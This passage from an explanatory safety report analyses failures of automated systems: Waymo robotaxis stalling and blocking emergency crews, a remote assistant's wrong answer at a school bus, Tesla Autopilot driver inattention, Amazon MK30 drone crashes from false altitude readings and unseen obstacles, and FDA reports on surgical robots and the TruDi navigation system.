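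Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stoppages looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure. That is mostly persuasive, since the cars did what Waymo had designed them to do when uncertain. But the number of requests for remote help depends on the software as well as on staffing. In response, Waymo began sending its cars information about regional outages so that they would cross dark intersections "more decisively". Fewer requests should mean shorter queues, but the cars will then make some decisions without the help they used to request. Waymo has not published how often those decisions are wrong.

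### Blocking emergency crews

Waymo told California's utilities commission that its stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The fire department's dispatch records list three such instances. At 2:20 p.m., the first crew to reach the burning substation had to move a Waymo car out of the way to let other units in. In the early evening another blocked a fire engine or similar unit on its way to a building fire, and a third held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late.

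SFMTA found 42 reported incidents involving automated cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six the previous Saturday. It considers this count too low because crews were busy with the emergency. The busiest period was from 6 to 8 p.m., although Waymo had suspended its service at 5:55. The suspension stopped new trips but left the stranded cars where they were.

Firefighters who need a car moved first try hand signals. If these fail, they speak to the company through the car's outside microphone and speaker, and if remote staff can't move the car, the company may hand control to the crew. The last two steps depend on the company responding. Waymo's hotline was overloaded that day, when the cars most needed moving. Emergency dispatchers called it 31 times, for a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes, and one dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold.

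Harmful stops also happen without power cuts. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of them, including about ten robotaxis that halted together in the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach and one that obstructed an ambulance near a fatal shooting in Austin. The reports show a variety of problems, but they can't be used to estimate how often stops cause harm, because the paper has no count of the stops that caused no trouble.

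On 8 July 2026 NHTSA (2026) wrote to all developers of driverless systems about their vehicles interfering with emergency crews. The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* quotes NHTSA as calling the inability to detect and respond to emergency scenes "a functional insufficiency", meaning a weakness in a system that has not malfunctioned. NHTSA also rejected the idea that such scenes are rare "edge cases" and asked for solutions by the end of the month.

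Texas requires operators to have emergency response plans, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). California will penalise a company whose car blocks emergency crews for more than 30 minutes, Moon reports in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (2026). That limit is lenient when the blocked vehicle is an ambulance. The rule could also miss a case like the one at the substation, where firefighters moved the car themselves.

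### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

A remote assistant can also answer promptly and be wrong. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin came towards a school bus that was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The car was the first vehicle to stop, and it then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out.

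This account comes from the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles, apparently all driven by humans, also passed the bus illegally, so the scene may have been easy to misread. The NTSB has not yet determined a cause, and the report doesn't describe what the assistant could see or how long they had to decide.

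The Austin event happened two months after Waymo finished installing the update for its earlier school bus failures. In the earlier failures, the software wrongly moved a car that had stopped or was about to stop. In Austin, the software correctly stopped the car and a person then caused it to drive on, so neither a better prediction model nor a different ranking of priorities would have helped.

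If the assistant wrongly answers "Yes", the car waits for a minute behind a bus that isn't loading, but if the assistant wrongly answers "No", the car may drive through a group of children. A safer design would let the car act on a single "Yes" but require a second person to confirm a "No" while the car's perception still finds signs of a stop arm or flashing lights. The second check would lengthen the queue during a power cut, but probably only a small share of a fleet's questions would be about school buses.

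Assistants' skill and working conditions also matter. Senator Markey (2026) questioned the companies about their remote operations and found that their policies, standards and required qualifications vary widely. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, told Insurance Journal (*Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025) that regulators need to set rules for how robotaxi operators use remote assistance.

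### Drivers who stop watching

With driver assistance, the person who has to step in is already in the car. For years, Tesla's Autopilot monitored the driver mainly by sensing small forces on the steering wheel. In August 2021 NHTSA opened an investigation after a series of crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot hit vehicles at emergency scenes. It upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA22-002, in June 2022 and closed it in April 2024.

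NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. It set aside about half because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off, or the crash was otherwise unrelated. The remaining 467 fell into three groups.

| Type of crash | Number |
|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver had time to respond to | 211 |
| Car left the road after the driver unintentionally switched off the steering function | 111 |
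| Car left the road in slippery conditions | 145 |

At least 13 of the crashes that NHTSA examined were fatal and apparently involved foreseeable misuse by the driver. In 59 of the frontal crashes that it could study closely, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds, and in 19 of those for ten seconds or more. Most drivers still braked or steered very late or not at all. NHTSA concluded that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot very freely but had a weak system for keeping them engaged. The counts don't show whether Autopilot crashes more often than a human driver, because NHTSA did not compare them with miles driven.

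In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, although it disagreed with NHTSA's analysis. A software update made the warnings more prominent, added checks when drivers used the steering function away from highways, and suspended the function for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. NHTSA later opened a query into whether the update was enough.

Experiments had given reason to expect this problem. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had volunteers fly a simulated aircraft while an automated monitor watched for faults and sometimes missed them. After about 20 minutes, volunteers whose monitor had constant reliability detected its failures much less often than those whose monitor varied in reliability. Volunteers checked the automation less when it performed steadily, so a manufacturer that makes its system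 more dependable, but not dependable enough to run unsupervised, can make its supervisor less likely to catch failures.

Checking that drivers look at the road does not fully solve this. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) describes a test-track study in which 76 people drove cars with highly reliable automation, then met an obstacle that the car would not avoid. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but 21 still hit the obstacle while looking at it, apparently because they expected the car to deal with it. Tesla's louder warnings should help a driver who is looking at a phone, but may do little for one who sees a stopped lorry and assumes that Autopilot has detected it too.

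Even a driver who doubts the automation needs time to react. According to the research that Exponent cites, attentive drivers take 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to respond to a hazard they expect, and 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected one at night. At 65 mph, a car travels 32 to 46 metres in the first case and 58 to 87 metres in the second before the driver begins to brake. Uber's operator in Tempe looked up only about a second before the impact. A system that alerts the driver at the last moment therefore leaves the driver responsible for a crash they can no longer prevent.

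### When to stay stopped

Stopping has two advantages as a default. A stationary car can't run into anyone, and it doesn't have to understand a confusing scene to stay where it is. Most of the stoppages in the San Francisco power cut ended without anyone having to retrieve the car. The Cruise crash also supports the default. Exponent's timeline shows that the dragging began when the robotaxi moved off again, although Tandon and colleagues describe a case, apparently this one, as an example of a sudden stop that caused more harm.

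The argument against the default is that the harm from a stop depends on the place and grows with time. Suppose a blocked lane causes expected harm r per minute and help will take t minutes to arrive. If the car moves instead, it has a probability p of causing harm of size L. The car should then stay put as long as

r × t < p × L.

After the Cruise collision, stopping and waiting was clearly right. p was high because the car had just hit something and its software had lost track of a pedestrian, and t would have been short because remote staff connected within seconds. Stopping and waiting was wrong for the car blocking the ambulance, because r was high, t was tens of minutes, and creeping to the kerb would probably have endangered nobody.

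A developer can roughly measure p in testing and can keep t short by employing enough assistants, so staffing is a safety requirement as much as a business decision. The car often can't determine r by itself, because its sensors can't detect an ambulance two streets away. Cities can supply some of that information. During the power cut, San Francisco sent automated-car companies messages at 5:32 and 5:37 p.m. telling them to avoid the area around the building fire. At 5:43 a dispatcher was calling Waymo about a car that fully blocked the street, and ten minutes later a dispatcher was still on hold.

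## Delivery drones: false altitude readings and unseen obstacles

Unlike a robotaxi, which is already on the ground even if it stops in the wrong lane, a delivery drone has to land under power, so its software must not switch off the motors until it has landed. All the crashes described below involve Amazon's drones, mostly the MK30, so they are better evidence of weaknesses in one company's designs than in the industry's.

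The MK30 takes off vertically and then flies on its wings, according to the FAA's *Estimated Noise Levels for Amazon Prime Air MK30 Drone* (2025). At the customer's address, it returns to vertical flight, descends and drops the package from about 13 feet. It then climbs and returns to Amazon's base to land. The ground at the drop zone therefore has to be clear, as does the air above it during both the descent and the climb.

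### How a drone estimates its height

A barometer estimates height from air pressure, which falls by about 12 pascals per metre near sea level, but a change in the weather can shift the estimate by several metres. Satellite navigation gives height above sea level, and the software subtracts the mapped height of the ground to get the drone's height above it. A downward-facing lidar measures the distance to the ground directly.

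Software usually combines these readings and gives the most weight to the most precise sensor. In a common method, each weight is proportional to 1/σ², where σ is the sensor's typical error. Suppose the barometer is accurate to 5 metres and the lidar to 0.1 metres, so that the lidar gets 2,500 times the weight. If the drone is at 66 metres and the lidar wrongly reads zero, the combined estimate is

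(66 × 1 + 0 × 2,500) / 2,501 ≈ 0.03 metres.

The barometer gives the correct altitude but has almost no effect on the combined estimate. A second sensor protects the drone only if the software first checks whether each reading is possible. A drone descending at 3 metres per second can't drop from 66 metres to zero in one second, so the software should reject the zero reading before combining it with others.

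A low altitude reading is not enough to establish that the drone has landed. The software can also check that the drone has stopped descending even though its motors are producing too little lift to hold it up. Switching the motors off late only leaves the propellers spinning on the pad for a few seconds, but switching them off at 66 metres makes the drone fall for 3.7 seconds and hit the ground at about 80 mph, ignoring air resistance.

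### The Pendleton crashes

Two MK30 drones fell at Amazon's test range in Pendleton, Oregon, in December 2024 after switching off too early. The first had dropped a package at a dummy house and flown back to an asphalt pad. As it began to land, its software cut the motors at 217 feet (66 metres).

Bloomberg reviewed NTSB documents on the crashes and reported, in an article carried by Claims Journal, that faulty lidar readings led the software to register a landing. A software update had made rain more likely to confuse the sensors. DroneDJ (2025) reports that the update had increased the lidar's sensitivity.

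A more sensitive lidar accepts weaker echoes, which helps over dark surfaces such as asphalt. But raindrops also return weak echoes. If the software takes the first echo strong enough to count, a drop half a metre below the sensor produces an altitude reading of half a metre. This mechanism is plausible but unconfirmed, because Amazon declined to describe how its altitude sensing works.

Sources disagree on whether it was raining. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* reproduces the NTSB's probable cause for one of the two aircraft, an improper altitude indication from a recent software update, which led to the loss of engine power. The probable cause mentions neither rain nor lidar, and the final report records no rain in the area. However, for a later crash at Pendleton, the NTSB used an observation from the airport's weather station, one nautical mile away and 20 minutes after the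 event. If it did the same in December, it could have missed a light shower.

Dust, like rain, can get between a lidar and the ground. In early 2025 Amazon said that dust at its Phoenix-area site could interfere with sensor readings and, in "extremely rare cases", produce inaccurate altitude data. Engineers who tested a repair only in rain could therefore miss the same weakness in a desert.

The update changed how the aircraft sensed its height, and the landing logic then acted on an incorrect height. Nothing in these accounts suggests that a trained component contributed to the failure.

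### The dispute over the contact switches

Amazon's previous model, the MK27, had a lidar and two "squat switches", metal prongs on its underside that pushed in when the aircraft touched the ground. One of the three unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg said the software confirmed a landing if two of the three sensors agreed. Amazon left the switches off the MK30.

Amazon called the reporting misleading. Its spokesperson, Kate Kudrna, said it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented a past accident. She said Amazon had found ways to replicate the removed sensors, and that the MK30 was safer and more reliable than its predecessors and met FAA requirements. Unmanned Airspace's *Amazon responds to media as NTSB releases findings from Oregon drone crashes* reports her saying that the company now uses "multiple sensor inputs" to keep false readings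 from causing crashes.

Kudrna has a point about the aircraft as a whole, since a redesign can remove one protection and add several others, but her argument is weak on this fault. Nothing presses on the prongs at 217 feet, so two switches would have outvoted one lidar unless they had also failed or the software had ignored them. Amazon's remedy, which the FAA approved in March 2025, also addresses the danger of relying on a single lidar reading.

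It is unclear why Amazon removed the switches. One of Bloomberg's sources suggested the reason was a change in how Amazon delivers packages. Amazon designed the MK27 to be able to land in customers' yards, but designed the MK30 only to drop packages there. However, the MK30 still has to detect when it has landed at the end of each normal flight.

### Two sensors in the same rain

A second lidar would have helped less than a switch. Suppose that it rains on 5% of flights, and that each of two lidars falsely detects the ground on 1% of rainy flights and never in dry weather. Each lidar then fails on 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 of all flights, or one in 2,000. An engineer's estimate of how often both fail on the same flight depends on what the engineer assumes about the rain.

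| Assumption | Calculation | Both lidars fail |
|---|---|---|
| Failures are independent over all flights | 0.0005² | 1 flight in 4 million |
| Failures are independent once it is raining | 0.05 × 0.01² | 1 flight in 200,000 |
| In rain, when one lidar fails, the other fails half the time | 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.5 | 1 flight in 4,000 |

Multiplying the two overall failure rates makes the pair look 20 times safer than it is, even if each lidar reacts to different raindrops. If both run the same over-sensitive software, the last row is more realistic, and the second lidar cuts the risk by little more than half. Safety engineers use the term common-cause failure when several components fail for the same reason.

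Rain that causes a false lidar reading doesn't also press a switch. If one lidar and two switches each fail once in 2,000 flights for unrelated reasons, the chance that two are wrong on the same flight is about 3 × 0.0005², or one in 1.3 million. This figure is optimistic because mud or ice could jam both switches. A requirement for "two independent sensors" is hard to test unless it lists the conditions, such as rain, dust and ice, in which they must not fail together.

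Drones in a fleet can also fail from the same cause. The two MK30s crashed four minutes apart, presumably because they were running the same software in the same weather. After the first crash, it would have been safer to keep the second drone flying while its battery lasted and let staff override the automatic shutdown, if the design allowed that. Ordering it to land at once, though a natural response, might have triggered the same fault.

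### A crane raised after the morning scan

Amazon's drones also depend on people to find obstacles. In Tolleson, Arizona, ground crews scanned the surrounding rooftops each morning and again around midday. On 1 October 2025 they scanned at about 6:58 a.m. and found no obstacles. A mobile crane had been folded at a nearby building site since 5:30, and workers raised it between 7:30 and 8:00. An MK30 drone flew into its boom at 9:49.

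The NTSB's factual record, available in NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N579PA* (2025), puts the top of the crane at about 197 feet, roughly three feet below the drones' planned route at about 200 feet. The crane operator estimated that the drones struck it at 150 to 165 feet, so either they were flying lower than planned or the estimate was wrong. The first drone's data don't show which, because the recording stopped about 150 feet short of the crane, with the drone still at about 200 feet.

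A second MK30 hit the same crane nine minutes after the first. According to NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA*, the second drone left the delivery centre at 9:56:25, more than seven minutes after the first drone's data had stopped. The record doesn't show what Amazon's staff knew by then. A rule that halts departures along a route when a drone on it stops sending data would have prevented the second crash without any improvement in obstacle detection.

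Visibility was 10 miles in calm daylight, so weather can't explain why neither drone avoided the crane. The NTSB's factual records don't cover what the MK30's trained perception software detected, or whether it was checking the path ahead during cruise. Avoiding a crane in flight looks feasible. At 67 mph a drone covers 30 metres a second. If it can accelerate sideways at 5 metres per second squared, it needs two seconds, or 60 metres, to move 10 metres to one side. A crane's boom should be detectable from further away than that in clear air. Either the perception software was supposed to watch for cranes and failed badly, or Amazon was relying on a scan that could be five hours old.

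The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, which represents private pilots, told the FAA that two drones hitting the same obstacle within minutes seemed to indicate a systemic problem. Daleo notes in *Amazon Drone Suffers Another Crash in Texas* that the association has used such crashes to argue against Part 108, the FAA's proposed rule for wider drone operations.

### Cables on the way up

Cables are harder to detect than cranes, and people rarely record exactly where household cables hang. In November 2025, an MK30 hit an internet cable in Waco. Amazon described the cable as thin and overhead in its statement in Air Freight News' *FAA probes Amazon after delivery drone snaps internet cable in Texas*.

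A year later, on 20 November 2026, an Amazon drone delivered shampoo to a backyard in Huntington Woods, a suburb of Detroit, and hit a fibre-optic cable as it climbed away. *Amazon Drone’s Attempt to Deliver Shampoo Goes Horribly Wrong* (Kimmins, 2026) quotes a witness: "It's going to come up under that wire. And it did." The drone lost a propeller and came down on the roof of a neighbour's garage or shed. *An Amazon Prime Air delivery drone struck a fiber-optic cable* (The Machine Record) reports that it also became entangled in power lines, and that the utility briefly cut power to the nearby home to remove it. Amazon said nobody was hurt. *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* (Aviation Week) reports that the FAA and the NTSB are investigating.

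A camera that spreads a 90-degree view over 2,000 pixels covers about 0.8 milliradians per pixel. A cable one centimetre thick fills less than half a pixel at 30 metres, a little over one pixel at 10 metres and about four at 3 metres. Depth is also hard to measure with stereo vision when the cable runs parallel to the line between the two cameras, because the method relies on matching the same point in both images and every point along the cable looks much like the next.

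These limits matter most in fast flight. A drone climbing at 3 metres per second that can brake at 3 metres per second squared needs only 1.5 metres to stop (v²/2a), so detecting the cable from 3 metres below could be enough. The MK30 can sense at least some objects overhead, since it detected a drone above it in a February 2025 test. Its resolution in that direction may be too low to pick out a cable, or its detector may have learned from too few examples of cables. Retraining would help only with the second problem.

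Both drones had also come down without hitting the cable, so a clear route existed. They may have moved sideways while over the yard, or drifted in the wind towards a cable that was already close. Climbing back up the same path would reduce the risk even without better detection, if the drone could hold its position accurately.

The same kind of collision had a much worse result in Huntington Woods, Michigan, than in Waco. When a six-propeller aircraft loses one propeller, it usually has to slow the opposite one to stay level, so the other four must each carry 50% more weight than before. The Waco drone kept enough lift and control to land itself. Its cable strike fell below the NTSB's threshold, but it was the clearest available warning of the Huntington Woods crash.

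### The apartment building in Richardson

Between those two events, on 4 February 2026, an MK30 flew into the side of an apartment building in Richardson, near Dallas. It fell onto a walkway and began to smoke, but firefighters found no fire, according to UAS Vision's *Amazon Delivery Drone Crashes in North Texas*. Nobody was hurt. BGR's *Amazon Drone Failed Miserably And Crashed Into An Apartment Building* reports that Amazon was still looking for the cause and said the drone was flying vertically at the time.

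A wall is broad and permanent, and it should appear on any map. The drone may have estimated its own position wrongly, which can happen when tall buildings reflect satellite signals. A gust, a mechanical fault or a perception error could also have sent it into the wall. The early reports give no reason to favour any of these explanations.

### A test of the emergency landing

In an emergency, Amazon's MK30 drone looks for a clear place to land, a procedure Amazon calls a safe contingent landing. According to Flying magazine, unexpected weather, obstacles, air traffic or several simultaneous system failures can trigger it, and Amazon tests it with blocked landing areas and fog.

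One such test at Pendleton, on 21 February 2025, ended in a crash. Amazon's staff placed a cart in the delivery area and flew a second drone over the MK30 while it hovered there. The MK30 detected the second drone and descended, hit the cart and came to rest on the ground beside it. It then made an unplanned ascent, began to oscillate and crashed. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* gives the probable cause as the aircraft's failure to keep clear of an obstacle, which led to a loss of control. Amazon reported no mechanical failure before the accident, and the weather was clear.

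The MK30 had the intruder above it and the cart below. The perception software may have missed the cart, or it may have detected the cart and the planner treated the intruder as the greater threat. Either way, a drone that can only escape downwards needs to check for obstacles below before it descends. The MK30 might have avoided both objects by stopping its descent above the cart or moving sideways.

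The second ascent points to a different fault from the one at Pendleton in December, when the software registered a landing in mid-air. In February, an aircraft that had already come to rest took off again. The software may not have registered the landing, or it may have tried to leave because the intruder was still overhead. The NTSB's report explains neither possibility. But it does show why engineers can't simply make the landing detector require much stronger evidence before it switches off the motors, since that would make an unwanted take-off more likely after a rough landing.

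The report's coded findings include "Aircraft control - Pilot", although nobody was aboard and the flight was meant to test an automatic response. Someone using those codes to search accident records for automation failures could miss this accident.

### Which crashes involved a trained part?

Some drone crashes have ordinary causes. Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 347993* (2023) reproduces an NTSB finding that an Amazon drone lost all power because staff had installed a battery without enough charge. In September 2024, two Amazon drones collided at Pendleton during tests of how they fly with a failed motor.

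| Event | Failure | Evidence about trained components |
|---|---|---|
| Battery failure, 2023 | Too little charge | None involved |
| Pendleton, September 2024 | Two drones collided in a motor-failure test | No public evidence either way |
| Pendleton, December 2024 | False altitude, motors off in the air | None implicated; sensing and landing logic |
| Pendleton, February 2025 | Hit a cart, then took off again | Perception possible for the cart; NTSB names no trained part |
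| Tolleson, October 2025 | Hit a crane raised after the scan | Possible; onboard detection not described |
| Waco, November 2025 | Hit a cable while climbing | Plausible; no published finding |
| Richardson, February 2026 | Hit a building in vertical flight | Cause unknown when reported |
| Huntington Woods, November 2026 | Hit a cable while climbing | Plausible; investigation open |

No investigator has publicly blamed a trained component for any of these events. The two cable strikes are the most plausible cases, because Amazon uses trained software to recognise obstacles. But an investigator would need the camera images to tell whether the detector missed a visible cable or the cameras never captured it well enough for any detector to recognise.

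### Amazon and the other operators

In the events above, five Amazon drones hit something during commercial service. Scientific American gives the company's total as roughly 16,000 deliveries, which makes the rate about one collision per 3,200. This is a rough figure because the delivery total may predate the latest crash and other collisions may have gone unreported. It also excludes crashes at Pendleton, where Amazon says it deliberately pushes aircraft to their limits. OPB's *Amazon drone deliveries nearly ready for prime time* (2022) found ten serious crashes there in FAA records, and Amazon said that those in 2021 and early 2022 involved a model it had since retired.

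Zipline has made more than 2.5 million deliveries and Wing almost half a million, both far more than Amazon. Amazon's crashes therefore come from a small part of the industry's flying, and its crash rate can't represent the rest of the industry. The delivery totals also don't show that Zipline and Wing are safer. Comparing the operators' safety would require counting all their collisions by the same rule, including minor ones such as the Waco cable strike.

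The designs also differ. Zipline's aircraft lowers a pod from about 300 feet, so the aircraft stays well above household cables, although the pod still has to pass them. At that height, the aircraft would also have cleared the Tolleson crane as it stood that morning, but the crane can extend to 300.6 feet.

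## Surgical robots and learned surgical guidance

Surgical robots have a much longer public record than delivery drones, but most of it concerns machines that make no decisions of their own. A surgeon at a console moves every instrument of a da Vinci robot. A navigation system only shows the surgeon, on a screen, where an instrument is inside the patient. Some experimental robots carry out steps of an operation by themselves.

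| | Who moves the instruments | What training may affect | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon-driven robot | Surgeon, through a console | Often nothing | Thousands of reports to the FDA |
| Navigation system | Surgeon, by hand | Anatomy and routes on the screen | About 100 reports on one product, two lawsuits |
| Autonomous robot | Software, under supervision | Every movement | Tests on animal organs and a few live animals |

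A robot's appearance doesn't reliably show how autonomous it is. In the live surgeries with humanoid robots that UC San Diego describes, including a gallbladder removal, surgeons controlled the robots from consoles.

### Fourteen years of FDA reports

The main study of surgeon-driven robots is still the one by Alemzadeh and colleagues, which *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* calls the most comprehensive source of data on adverse events. Their software searched more than 2.9 million records in MAUDE, the FDA's database of device reports, for the names of surgical robots and their makers. It then processed the written descriptions using dictionaries of injuries, operations, instruments and malfunctions, with grammatical rules for negation so that "no injury" would not count as an injury. The researchers checked the results of each step by hand.

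"Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery" found 10,624 reports from 2000 to 2013 in MAUDE, the FDA's database of medical device reports. Manufacturers and distributors submitted 98% of them. The reports covered 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries, 8,061 malfunctions and 1,028 events with another label or none. American surgeons performed about 1.75 million robotic operations in that time, so there were about six reports per 1,000 operations. The true rate was probably higher, since hospitals that published their own records had malfunctions in 3% of operations on average, more than six times the malfunction rate in MAUDE.

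The researchers read all 86 death reports from before 2013. The people who filed them attributed 43 deaths to the inherent risks of surgery, 10 to the patient's history and six to mistakes by staff, and gave no cause for the other 27. Of 410 injury reports, 254 involved a device malfunction. The share is probably lower across robotic surgery as a whole, because staff are less likely to report an injury to a device database if the device seemed to work.

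The faults differed greatly in their consequences. One report can appear in several rows or columns of this table.

| Fault | Reports | Injury reports | Death reports | System restarted | Switched to non-robotic surgery | Postponed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken or burnt pieces fell into the patient | 1,557 | 119 | 1 | 3 | 38 | 5 |
| Electrical arcing or damaged tip covers | 1,111 | 193 | 0 | 2 | 18 | 0 |
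| Instrument moved unintentionally, didn't work or wasn't recognised | 1,078 | 52 | 2 | 31 | 93 | 21 |
| System error | 536 | 23 | 1 | 231 | 330 | 133 |
| Lost or blurred video | 275 | 18 | 0 | 53 | 145 | 94 |

Arcing accounted for the most injuries, such as burns to nearby tissue, in these categories, but it rarely stopped an operation. System errors and video problems seldom injured anyone directly and made up only 7.4% of all reports, but they accounted for 82% of restarts and 59% of switches to non-robotic surgery. A designer who looked only at injuries would prioritize better insulation and might overlook the faults that most often made the robot unavailable during surgery.

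The annual number of reports rose about 32-fold between 2006 and 2013, while the number of operations rose tenfold, so reports per operation roughly tripled. The robots had probably not become three times as dangerous, because injuries and deaths stayed at about 83 per 100,000 operations from 2007 onwards. The manufacturer changed how it reported broken instrument cables in 2012, and the FDA and the press drew attention to robotic surgery in early 2013. Both would have increased reports even if the operations themselves had not changed.

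Reported death rates also differed greatly by type of operation. From 2007 to 2013 there were 52.2 reported deaths per 100,000 operations on the heart, chest, head and neck, against 5.7 in gynaecology, urology and general surgery. Surgeons abandoned the robot about three times as often in the first group. The difference in injuries, 91.0 against 71.5 per 100,000, could be due to chance. Heart surgery is more dangerous with or without a robot, and surgeons had less robotic experience in the first group's fields. The researchers also had to estimate the number of operations in that group by subtracting the other specialties from the total. Still, a robot's good record in prostate surgery is weak evidence that it will do well in heart surgery, so a surgical robot's ODD has to include the type of operation, just as a car's includes the weather.

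Later studies also found mostly mechanical problems. Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues (2024), in *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty*, counted 546 events in 521 MAUDE reports on hip-replacement robots from 2017 to 2021. Of these events, 304 were hardware failures during surgery. In gynaecology, reports from 2010 to 2020 mainly concerned instruments and accessories. This may be partly because a snapped instrument tip is easier to recognise than a software error.

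### When the robot stops

The da Vinci monitors its own components and stops in a safe state when it detects a fault it can't clear. After a recoverable error, the team can restart the system and continue. After a non-recoverable one, they have to finish without the robot, either with hand-held instruments through small incisions or by converting to open surgery. Of the 536 reports of system errors, 62% mentioned switching to one of these methods and 43% mentioned a restart. In some cases the team tried a restart before switching.

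One report from a heart or chest operation shows how a patient can be harmed even when a robot correctly detects its own fault and stops. An electronic component failed and caused a non-recoverable error. The surgeon chose to operate the endoscope, the camera inside the body, by hand instead of abandoning the robot. The operation took very long, the carbon dioxide that held the body cavity open escaped, and the patient was injured. Alemzadeh and colleagues also point to inadequate training and troubleshooting procedures for such errors.

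Nothing in this sequence depends on machine learning, so a robot that uses it would need the same protections. Its error message should state whether a restart can help and when the team should stop trying. The hospital needs the instruments to finish by hand and a surgeon with enough practice to do so, even if nearly all its operations of that kind are robotic. Early checks also help. Of the 1,019 malfunctions that teams found before surgery began, only 22 led to a postponement or a different method.

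Error messages of this kind wouldn't reveal that a trained model had mistaken an artery for a bile duct. The surgeon would have to notice the mistake, perhaps after an hour of watching without touching the controls, as drivers do when they supervise reliable automation.

Alemzadeh and colleagues suggest software barriers that would keep instruments out of parts of the body where they would be dangerous. These barriers work only if the software accurately locates both the instrument and the patient's anatomy.

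### How navigation matches a scan to a patient

Navigation systems for sinus surgery already try to provide those positions. Before the operation, a CT scanner produces a three-dimensional image of the patient's head. During the operation, a tracker measures the position of the instrument's tip, for example with a magnetic field around the head. The scan and the tracker use different coordinates, so the software has to find the rotation R and the shift t that line them up, a step called registration.

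In a simple version, the surgeon touches several points on the patient's face with a tracked probe. The software then chooses R and t to make the sum

Σ |R pᵢ + t − qᵢ|²

as small as possible, where pᵢ is the position of a point in the scan and qᵢ is the position of the same point on the patient. After that, it can convert any position of the instrument into a position on the scan.

Skin moves when a probe presses on it, so the measured points are slightly wrong, and the error can grow with depth inside the head. Suppose the points on the face span 60 millimetres and an error of 1 millimetre at one edge tilts the match by 1/60 of a radian. At a target 90 millimetres behind the face, the displayed position will be off by 90/60, or 1.5 millimetres. The points on the face can still match well, so a low registration error doesn't guarantee accuracy at the target. The bone between the rearmost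 sinus and the carotid artery, which supplies the brain, can be less than a millimetre thick.

Other errors arise later. If the sensor that tracks the patient's head slips, every displayed position shifts. Metal can distort a magnetic tracker's field, and the surgeon may have removed tissue that still appears in the scan. A surgeon can test the system by touching a recognisable landmark and checking that the screen shows the same point, but this confirms accuracy only at that place and time.

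A trained model can add a different kind of error. If it outlines the artery in the wrong place on the scan, the display can show the instrument's exact position with the wrong label next to it. The two kinds of error need separate fixes, because better registration wouldn't correct the outline and retraining the model wouldn't correct a slipped sensor.

### The TruDi reports

TruDi is a navigation system for sinus surgery sold by Acclarent, which Integra LifeSciences bought from Johnson & Johnson in 2024. Acclarent announced in 2021 that the software would use machine learning. A Reuters investigation, republished by Tuoi Tre News as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), compared the reports the FDA received about TruDi before and after that change.

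TruDi had been on the market for about three years by then, and the FDA had received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. The FDA has since received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. These reports describe injuries to 10 or more patients from late 2021 to November 2025. In most of these cases, the system allegedly gave the surgeon wrong information about where the instruments were inside the patient's head. In one, cerebrospinal fluid leaked from the patient's nose, and in another the surgeon punctured the base of the skull.

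Two patients had strokes after damage to a carotid artery, one following an operation in June 2022 and the other in May 2023. Both sued in Texas, alleging that TruDi's AI contributed to their injuries. One suit claims that the product was arguably safer before the change and that Acclarent rushed the technology to market with a goal of "only 80% accuracy" for some of it. That figure can't be judged without knowing what it measured. Routes that avoid an artery in only 80% of patients would be alarming, but an 80% overlap between the software's outline of a small sinus and an expert's might be unremarkable.

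Acclarent denies the allegations and says it distributed TruDi but didn't design or manufacture it. Integra says there is "no credible evidence" of a causal connection between any injury and the system or its AI, and that the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong. Both lawsuits were ongoing when Reuters published its investigation, and a court order kept important records from the public.

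### Did the learned feature cause the increase?

The annual rate of reports rose about ninefold, from 2.7 (eight in three years) to about 25 (100 in about four years), so the longer period after the change explains little of the increase.

Wider use and changed reporting habits could explain much more of the increase. Reuters gives no count of TruDi operations. For surgical robots, reports rose about three times as fast as operations between 2006 and 2013. If surgeons used TruDi three times as often after 2021, and staff became three times as likely to report a problem, that alone would produce a ninefold increase in reports. Both assumptions are unverified but plausible for a new product that has attracted lawsuits. The FDA also sometimes receives several reports about one incident.

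The injury reports should depend less on reporting habits, but there are few of them. Assume that the risk of an injury per operation never changed, and let s be the share of all TruDi operations that took place before the learned feature arrived. The probability that at most one of the 11 reported injuries would fall in that period is

(1 − s)¹¹ + 11s(1 − s)¹⁰.

If surgeons used TruDi equally often every year, s is 3/7 and the probability is about 2%, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. If they used it three times as often per year after the change, s is 1/5 and the probability rises to 32%. Whether the injuries look suspicious could therefore depend on the number of operations, which Integra should be able to estimate from its instrument sales.

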